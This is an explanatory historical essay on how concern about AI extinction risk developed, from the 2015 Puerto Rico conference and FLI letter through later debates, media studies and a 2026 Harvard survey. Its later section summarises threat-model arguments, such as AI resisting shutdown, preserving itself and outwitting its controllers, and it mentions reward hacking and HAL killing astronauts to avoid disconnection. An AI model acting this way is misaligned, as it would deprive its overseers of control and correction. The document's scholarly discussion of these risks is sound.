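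That summer, Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, arguing that superintelligent machines could be catastrophic unless people first worked out how to control them. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) describes the widely repeated comments of Musk and Hawking as apparently "heavily informed" by the book. This is plausible for Musk, but Hawking's article appeared before the book.

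Musk made his best-known comment on 24 October, when he answered an audience question at an MIT aerospace conference. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes him as saying that if he were to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", meaning AI. The headline left out both qualifications. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had spoken "in no uncertain terms" and reported that he also wanted an international framework to regulate AI.

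### The guests and the programme

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI. The committee included both chairs of the 2009 panel, all three founders of DeepMind, and Peter Norvig, who had challenged Kurzweil's curves at the 2007 Summit. Nobody on it came from MIRI or the FHI. Tallinn helped pay for the meeting, and the Cambridge centre helped organise it.

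The caption to the group photograph names 79 people. Google sent its general counsel and several researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students with whom Hinton had made his 2012 breakthrough. The academics included economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, among them Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI. Bostrom, Price, Yudkowsky, Vinge, Hanson and Hibbard also attended. Kurzweil, who had been on the programme of every Summit, is in neither the photograph nor the conference programme.

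The organisers admitted no media and forbade anyone to share a participant's talk or statements without permission. They said this was to encourage "candid and constructive discussions". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* calls the conference "a genuinely secretive event", which the institute had planned for at least six months without alerting reporters. The secrecy probably helped researchers who feared that talk of superintelligence would damage their reputations. Most speakers later posted their slides, but because of the secrecy, historians cannot tell who objected to what in the discussions.

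The programme began with subjects that sceptics already took seriously. After a morning of overviews, participants spent Saturday's main session on jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning they discussed whether and when people would build human-level AI. The organisers asked them to wait until the afternoon to raise questions about what would happen next, including whether machines would have goals. That afternoon, a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" included talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk and a panel that included Vinge and Yudkowsky. Monday's sessions covered law and ethics. The organisers also set aside more than two hours each afternoon for "free play" and small discussions on the beach.

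### A letter that sceptics could sign

Six days after the conference ended, the institute published an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among its first signatories. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning.

The letter, which accompanied the research agenda by Russell and colleagues, refers to "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and recommends research on how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding "potential pitfalls". Its main demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "risk". People who expected superintelligence by 2040 and people who thought the idea absurd but wanted safer self-driving cars could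 both sign it. The 2009 panel had summarized a similar range of opinion with the opposite emphasis, as "overall skepticism".

The agenda is more explicit, but it also puts the near future first. Russell and colleagues began with unemployment, liability for accidents, autonomous weapons and privacy, then turned to making AI systems reliable, secure and open to human control. The long-term part follows, which they justified on the condition that AI has a "non-negligible probability" of surpassing people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future.

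They gave two reasons for accepting this condition. The first is that experts have been badly wrong before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The second is that people insure their homes against fire even though a fire is unlikely. Rutherford's mistake is a reason to avoid certainty, but AI also has a history of experts who overestimated progress, including I. J. Good. The comparison with insurance is incomplete because an insurer pays if the house burns down, whereas research on AI might turn out to be useless when people need it.

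Many of the technical problems were the same whether superintelligence was near or far. A proof that a program is safe, for example, has this form:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the program's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

The proof gives no protection if the assumption φ is false in the real world or the requirement ψ is not what people wanted. This is as true of a self-driving car as of a superintelligence. A machine that rewrites itself would also need assurance that a successor using the same rules will reason correctly. It could not get this by proving those rules consistent, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The participant list, Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), describes Benja Fallenstein of MIRI as working on such problems.

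The letter's wording made it easy to sign but left out most of what people disagreed about. It gives no dates or probabilities, and it does not propose a slowdown or government regulation of AI, which Musk had urged three months earlier. It also calls for systems that do what we want but does not specify who "we" are. Hibbard signed the letter even though he had asked after the 2009 panel which humans would control the machines.

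The ecologist Salvador Pueyo made a broader version of this complaint in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). He objected that researchers on superintelligence treated the danger as a technical problem rather than a political one. He imagined an economy in which engineers had solved the technical problem and firms competed to grow. Firms grow by keeping what remains of their output after wages, payments to investors, depreciation and taxes. Competition would therefore favour firms that paid people less and less, until the economy grew without benefiting anybody, including the rich. This outcome depends on his assumption that governments would do almost nothing to stop it. Russell and his co-authors did list inequality and tax policy as research subjects, so the criticism fits their agenda less well than it fits the letter. But they asked how society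 should adapt to very capable AI, not whether companies should be free to build it.

### What Musk's money paid for

On 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million gift to the institute. In the press release, which Siegel (2015) reprinted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, he said he agreed with the leading researchers who were calling AI safety important. The letter does not contain the word "safety", but Musk had been at the conference and knew what many of the signatories meant.

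The institute invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of the money, and nearly 300 did. Open Philanthropy thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover, so it added $1.186 million. In July the institute announced grants to 37 projects, averaging a little under $200,000 each. Three were on how AI systems could learn what people prefer by observing their behaviour. Others were on machines that explain their decisions, human control of weapons, the economic effects of AI, and how to keep a superintelligence's interests aligned with human values. Fallenstein led the superintelligence project at MIRI, which was now competing for money with mainstream computer scientists.

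Part of Open Philanthropy's contribution let the institute fund short projects without leaving some of Musk's gift unspent. The gift had to be spent evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If $500,000 of the first year's money went to one-year projects, only $1.5 million would be committed for each of the next two years, and a total of $1 million would go unspent.

Open Philanthropy called this the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It was pleased with the result but said the research might prove useless and some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere. It also noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and researchers at leading institutions withdrew some strong proposals between rounds, perhaps because the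 money no longer seemed worth the effort.

### Why researchers had changed their minds

Selman had co-chaired the 2009 panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his Sunday talk, he recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings had come from outside the field, and AI researchers had found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, progress seemed to be "accelerating dramatically".

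Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had written programs that could plan and reason, assuming that something else would supply a description of the world. Even Stanley, the robot car that Thrun's team raced across a desert in 2005, drove "blind". Now a program could recognise what was in front of it and pass the result to those older methods. Selman attributed much of the change to deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the 1980s but had needed far more data and computing power. He said that researchers had not predicted this and that many had abandoned neural networks. He also mentioned the scale of commercial investment. He did not list Bostrom's book, the Summits or any other outreach among his reasons.

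People who had worked on outreach gave much the same explanation. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) attributed the timing of researchers' concerns to deep learning and other advances that had made distant effects of AI "suddenly seem pressing". He directed the Cambridge centre and might have been expected to credit its work. But his answer also helped the cause, because a warning is more persuasive if it seems to come from the facts rather than from a campaign.

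Some evidence suggests that progress in AI was not the only thing that changed people's minds. The median date for human-level AI in surveys did not get closer until about 2016, so if researchers had become more worried by 2015, it was apparently not because they expected AI sooner. However, the surveys had different respondents and may have missed a real change. Better evidence comes from Andrew Ng, who had been on the 2009 panel and had since built AI systems at Google and Baidu. He knew the recent advances as well as anyone and was not alarmed.

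Outreach had a clearer effect on what the participants discussed. The programme listed containment and "friendly AI" among the questions for Sunday afternoon, and Selman's slides contain the phrase "Friendly AI by design", which he associated with Russell. Those ideas had come from Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, not from the success of image recognition. The money also came through outreach. Tallinn had discovered the subject on a blog, and Musk had heard about the danger from Hassabis. Deep learning is probably the main reason so many researchers were willing to come, but without a decade of outreach the conference might not have happened.

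Those who agreed that the subject mattered did not agree on what to do about it. Selman pointed out that the biologists of 1975 could reduce their risks by containing their experiments. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, including separate programs to monitor them.

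### The headlines and the objections

Barring reporters from the conference did not improve coverage of the letter. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, complained that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic" and a warning of "a robot uprising", a phrase journalists had also used about the Cambridge centre. In July, a report carried by the Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015), quoted Tegmark as saying that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues". Fortune (2015) did better, telling readers that the feared disasters were not "the typical Hollywood fare".

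Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote an essay responding to what he called "harrowing headlines" (Littman, 2015). He considered the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". One of his arguments, according to *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015), was that many problems involved in intelligence are NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method of solving them exactly stays fast as they get larger. If each item added to a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items, so even exponential improvements in hardware bring slow progress.

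This is a serious objection to the idea that intelligence can grow without limit. It is weaker against the claim that machines could greatly surpass people, because people face the same mathematical obstacles and manage with approximate answers. The institute gave Selman $24,950 to study what computational complexity implies for the growth of AI. In the project summary, which Kumar (2016) published in *AI Researcher Bart Selman*, Selman described a general consensus that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades. Ó hÉigeartaigh had written a month after the conference that most experts thought it was at least decades away, and possibly centuries.

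Two prominent signatories shared some of Littman's doubts. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, wrote that an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists understood about the limits of learning and reasoning, though they conceded that nobody had studied the question deeply. They were more concerned about software errors, cyberattacks, confusion when control passes between people and machines, and the effect of automation on wages. They also worried about machines that take instructions too literally, such as a car that drives at 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They noted that many stories about superintelligence are versions of this problem. They wanted research on loss of control even if the risk was "very small and far in the future". The letter had been written so that people with their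 views could support it.

Ng disagreed about that research. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years, and he did not know how to do anything useful about it now. He was more worried about job losses. Rodney Brooks had already questioned whether deep learning was the breakthrough it seemed. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, he described a program that correctly labels a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. With his title, "Mistaking Performance for Competence", he warned against assuming that such a program understands what a person would.

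Tegmark answered several of these objections. He wrote that an AI need not be evil to be dangerous, just as people who do not hate ants will still flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. He told those who thought human-level AI too distant to matter that most of the AI researchers at the conference had put the odds of seeing it in their lifetime above 50 per cent. Pressenza, a news agency, reports that most of them guessed it would arrive before 2060. As in the earlier conference surveys, the respondents were hardly a fair sample, since they had accepted an invitation to discuss the future of AI. Their guess has still held up better than Ng's, judging by the forecasts of late 2026.

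## What later debate about AI took from these events

In May 2023, eight years after the Puerto Rico conference, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

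All five had some connection to the earlier events or the writings behind them. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had spoken at the 2010 Summit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. Hinton and Bengio had signed the 2015 open letter, though it did not mention extinction. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the "doomer" canon (the writings of people who expect AI to end in disaster) inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

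Connections like these are weak evidence of influence. Hinton left Google in the same month as the statement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he said he wanted to speak freely about the damage Google's AI systems might do. He was worried about new machines, and he may have reached that view without any conference influencing him.

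### Words and arguments that lasted

Some early terms survived with narrower meanings, while "Friendly AI" largely gave way to "alignment". Swoboda and colleagues treat "technological singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion, only one of the three meanings Yudkowsky distinguished in 2007. Bostrom had defined existential risk to include any permanent loss of humanity's potential, but Swoboda and colleagues found that people now mostly use the term for extinction, and they proposed defining it that way. Price had narrowed the term similarly for newspaper readers in 2013.

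Later debate changed the wording of the early arguments more than the arguments themselves. Swoboda and colleagues set out a five-step version of the usual argument for expecting a very capable AI to escape control, and each step has a precedent in the early talks and papers.

| Step in the argument | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| People cannot easily state exactly what they want a machine to do. | Bostrom's 2002 machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device |
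| Almost any goal gives the machine reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. | Omohundro's talk at the 2007 Summit |
| A machine that improves itself may soon surpass people. | Good's 1965 paper and Chalmers's 2009 talk |
| The machine will resist attempts to switch it off or change its goal. | Omohundro's chess program |
| A superintelligence will outwit people who try to regain control. | Vinge's 1993 prisoner with slow-witted jailers |

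Swoboda and colleagues cite Good's paper and the 2008 version of Omohundro's, so the connection is more than a resemblance. Omohundro's argument is the easiest to trace from a conference talk to the later debate. He presented it at the Summit, then published it for AI researchers, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* as "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. But Omohundro was already working on self-improving AI when the institute invited him, so he might well have published the argument without the invitation.

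Swoboda and colleagues describe another route to extinction, through accidents and the misuse of AI, especially to make weapons. The concern about misuse owes much less to the Summits. Urbina and colleagues (2022) showed that a program for designing medicines could generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. Joy had feared this kind of misuse in 2000, but Omohundro and Yudkowsky had concentrated on machines that do harm nobody wants.

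Researchers also turned some of the early worries into ordinary computer science. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and five co-authors listed five problems that people could study in existing systems. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit that paper with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical programme. One of the problems is "reward hacking", in which a program gets a high score without doing its job, a danger Omohundro had also discussed. Another arises when a program meets conditions unlike those it learned from, as in Yudkowsky's story about tanks and cloudy days. But statisticians had been studying that problem for their own reasons, so its place on the list may owe little to Yudkowsky.

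The people and organisations behind the early events stayed in the debate, but their recommendations changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky told the Oxford conference that regulation offered no easy solution, and asked for mathematical research. By 2025, when he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI was asking governments to stop the most advanced AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, proposed no restrictions in its 2015 letter, but in October 2025 it published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The early events can explain why these people were still warning about AI risk, but not why they came to want a ban.

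### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people who worry about extinction from AI formed a community with its own way of producing knowledge. The abstract of Ahmed's talk at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, lists community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions as the four activities they examined, and does not include conferences.

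Ahmed and her colleagues described an existing community, so their list is better evidence of what holds it together than of how it began. But the list agrees with other evidence about how people joined. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many of the field's most prominent researchers say they entered it because of Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter story. Muehlhauser had heard much the same from MIRI's new donors and researchers in 2013.

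The case that the conferences influenced the field's funding is stronger. Karnofsky cited reports from Puerto Rico among his reasons for changing his mind about AI risk. He led Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. According to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, the funder has spent more than $205 million on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Nobody can say how much of this Karnofsky would have supported if the conference had never taken place. But even a slight influence on him would probably have mattered more than the conference's effect on most others who heard about it.

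University researchers were slower to accept the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI systems work internally, compared their suspicion to how people feel about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Hughes and Rayner had made religious comparisons at the Oxford conference in 2008, and this impression persisted after the early events. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to one training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, which suggests that recent progress in AI attracted many more newcomers than the Summits had.

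The early organisations still stand out in the research literature. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected AI safety papers partly from a list of laboratories and institutes. The list includes MIRI, the FHI, the Cambridge centre and DeepMind, which all existed by the end of 2012, as well as much newer bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute.

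### The charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Their 2024 paper concerns seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In Gebru and Torres's view, racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people persist in the movement to build AGI, and its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises the thesis.

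The argument divides eugenics into two waves, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and tried to stop those they considered unfit from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering offered a way to change human beings within one generation. Globaia's guide to the paper lists the Singularity Summit among the institutions of singularitarianism. The guide also cites a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks about "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than others and so lower the intelligence of the species.

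This account is clearly right that Yudkowsky met the Singularity Institute's other founders through transhumanist circles and that Bostrom's definition of existential risk reflected transhumanist values. Its link to eugenics is less well supported. Bostrom included dysgenic pressures in his list of risks, but thought they were too slow to matter before other developments overtook them. Wanting to improve human abilities is also different from wanting the state to decide who may have children, though both raise the question of who decides what counts as an improvement.

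Ozy Brennan replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan granted that the label picks out some real common assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will do much to determine what happens. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree about elections and free speech but disagree about almost everything else.

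Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists fear advanced AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Somebody who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will prioritise it over climate change, whether or not they care about the distant future. James Hughes, who had criticised the 2007 Summit while speaking there, also rejected the label. He and Eli Sennesh argued that it lumps together philosophies that contradict one another.

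Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the ancestry, that does not settle whether the warnings are true, because people can hold a correct belief for bad reasons. Their other argument doesn't depend on history. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints in part, they write that engineers can test a system with a specific use, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Russell and his co-authors had met a similar difficulty with proofs of safety in 2015 and concluded that the problem needed research. Gebru and Torres ask why anyone should build such a system at all. Yudkowsky now asks the same question, for very different reasons.

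### Whether the early events divided safety from ethics

Gebru is a leading figure in AI ethics, a field whose researchers study the harm that AI systems already do, such as discrimination in hiring. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far it has separated from AI safety. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that were off the subject, which left 6,442 by 20,690 authors. They gave each paper a score:

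Safety score = number of safety keywords matched ÷ number of safety and ethics keywords matched

A paper scores 1 if it is purely about safety and 0 if it is purely about ethics. Only 9.5 per cent of the papers fell in between, and the rest divided almost equally between the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. The share was 73.5 per cent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than either of these because a collaboration between the fields counts against both but only once in the total. These percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 collaborations were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were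 between one of each. If people had chosen partners without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have been between the fields.

The gap is large, though the method probably exaggerates it. An author's score comes from their papers, so co-authors, who share at least one paper, tend to get similar scores. Half of the 4,564 authors had also matched keywords from both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how easily chains of co-authors link the two fields. Five steps connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. The 1 per cent of authors with the most connections lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, and removing the top 100 authors eliminates these paths. Roytburg and Miller emphasise both findings, but with shuffled labels the share was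 still 52.9 per cent and the paths also disappeared. Any network with a few very well-connected people is fragile in this way, so this result is weak evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

The study starts in 2020 and cannot show what caused the divide. The early events probably contributed to one side of it. Most Summit speakers who discussed danger were concerned with superintelligence, and Hibbard and Hughes complained that the conference neglected questions of power and work. But the later meetings did cover such questions. The 2009 Asilomar panel had a subgroup on ethics and law, and the Puerto Rico conference opened its main discussions with jobs.

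Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics, the other side of the divide, to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its two main conferences began in 2018, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, three years after the Puerto Rico meeting. Also in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. People would have studied such failures even if the Singularity Summits had never taken place.

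Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers from those two conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harm, and the safety papers dealt more with risks that more capable systems might create. Both sets of papers discussed the problems of systems nobody can inspect, results nobody can reproduce, and weak governance. This overlap suggests the separation between the two fields has as much to do with institutions and loyalties as with subject matter.

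The two sides also use the same words for different things. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents on "safety". The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* includes protection from discrimination and from careless use of data. California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, mainly covers mass casualties and huge financial losses. A company could satisfy either document and fail the other. At a British government summit on AI in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures. By then, Bostrom's term "existential risk" was familiar enough for a politician to dispute what it should cover.

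### Three decades of The New York Times

Newspaper coverage is one way to check whether the early events changed what the public heard about AI. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) analysed more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They selected over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three people to read each one. The readers rated each paragraph's relevance and optimism, and noted whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears, including loss of control.

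AI's share of the newspaper's coverage fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. But among articles that mentioned AI, the proportion expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. There were also many more articles about AI by then, so readers' exposure to this fear grew far more than the proportion did.

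Fast and Horvitz called the cause of the 2009 rise in coverage "unclear" and mentioned two developments that came before it, the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar panel. Horvitz had set up and co-chaired that panel, so he was not a neutral judge, but the dates fit. Markoff's story appeared in July 2009, and Fast and Horvitz illustrate the fear of losing control with a 2009 passage about scientists debating limits on AI research. The Summits fit less well, since coverage did not take off during their first three years. Neural networks do not fit perfectly either, because Hinton's famous result on recognising objects came three years after coverage began to rise.

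The readers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles could change the figure for any one year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear as present even if only one of the three readers saw it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of those it selected did not express the concern. Requiring two readers to agree removed all the false cases but missed 41 per cent of the real ones. As a further check, they trained a program to find the same fear in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and its frequency there followed a similar trend.

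The study has some bearing on the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown such a link, though one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. Over the same years, articles about AI in *The New York Times* became more likely to mention both loss of control and damage to jobs. One fear evidently did not displace the other in that newspaper, although both might still compete for research money or politicians' time.

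### Films and chatbots

The idea that machines might turn on people is older than these conferences. Wang quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a catastrophe in which machines come to dominate us. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, and *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) brought hostile machines to very large audiences. A sceptic can reasonably argue that statements like the one in 2023 would have appeared even without the conferences, once AI became powerful enough.

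Films alone don't explain when concern rose. *The Terminator* was already out in the late 1980s, when fear of losing control made up a much smaller share of AI coverage. Fast and Horvitz found that the newspaper's own "science fiction" label was most closely associated with AI articles in the early 1990s, well before coverage took off. They also found that AI articles became more likely to mention fiction over the years, so films may have gained influence as the technology came closer to what they depicted.

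The content of the later arguments is a better test of where they came from. The 2023 statement gives no reason why AI might cause extinction, so it fits the films as well as it fits Bostrom. In the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, however, the machine needs no malice, and its makers fail because they cannot say precisely what they want. Like that machine, HAL resists being switched off, but few viewers would conclude from the film that almost any goal leads to such resistance. That claim came through Omohundro and Bostrom. Good had advised the director of *2001*, so the films and the theory were not entirely separate sources.

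Swoboda and colleagues argue that ChatGPT created the recent interest in AI, and that worry about extinction followed as companies developed AI faster. They are responding to critics who say that talk of extinction created the excitement and brought in investment. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. The order of events supports their argument, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk six months later.

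The earlier rise in *The New York Times* was under way more than ten years before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot explain it. Nor do they explain why so many prominent people chose to speak about extinction rather than jobs, cheating or false information, since a chatbot that writes essays does not by itself suggest human extinction. By 2023, however, the early events had helped to produce an argument connecting the two, as well as organisations ready to collect signatures. ChatGPT probably determined when the public paid attention, while the older writings and institutions had more influence on what people heard. These influences are not fully separate, because OpenAI itself grew partly out of Musk's fear of superintelligence.

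### One evening at Harvard

Hardly anyone has measured how hearing these arguments in person affects an audience. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Soares did so at a public event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

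About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range. The mean, with each range counted at its midpoint, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one afterwards and 6 chose a lower one.

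The effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people, so it may be due to chance. The rise among newcomers is less likely to be due to chance, and they also became more confident in their answers. This does not show that they became more accurate, because people often feel surer of a case after hearing one side argued well, although Kestin did raise objections with Soares.

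The survey has serious limits. Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and half did not complete both surveys. Some may have given higher answers because they knew what the speaker hoped for. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and measured opinions only on the night, so nobody knows how many people had returned to their earlier view a month later.

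None of the early conference surveys allows a similar comparison, because researchers questioned people at the Oxford meetings and the 2009 AGI conference only once. The high estimates of risk in Oxford could therefore reflect either what participants heard there or what they already believed. Müller and Bostrom had the same difficulty when they wrote to people who had attended conferences months earlier.

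The Harvard figures give a rough idea of how much the Summits could have done directly. If each of the seven drew 800 people, nobody came twice, and a third went home more worried, the total would be fewer than 1,900 people over seven years. The true number was probably smaller, since many attendees already knew the arguments and many of the talks had nothing to do with AI risk. An effect of that size could not change national opinion unless a few of those people had unusual amounts of money, authority or skill at persuading others.

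National opinion is now fairly sympathetic to the concern, at least when polls use the wording of the 2023 statement. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters polled by YouGov agreed with the statement. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. At the Harvard event in March 2026, 93 per cent of the 89 people agreed before the talk and 96 per cent afterwards. The 2026 audience was already interested, so its answers cannot show that the public had become more worried since 2023.

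The poll also cannot show where the people who agreed got the idea. YouGov asked its question two months after the statement and eight months after the release of ChatGPT, when newspapers were covering both heavily. Somebody could have agreed because of Hinton's warnings, a conversation with a chatbot or a film they saw as a teenager. The wording did not exist before May 2023, so no earlier poll can show how many people would have agreed with it in 2005 or 2015.
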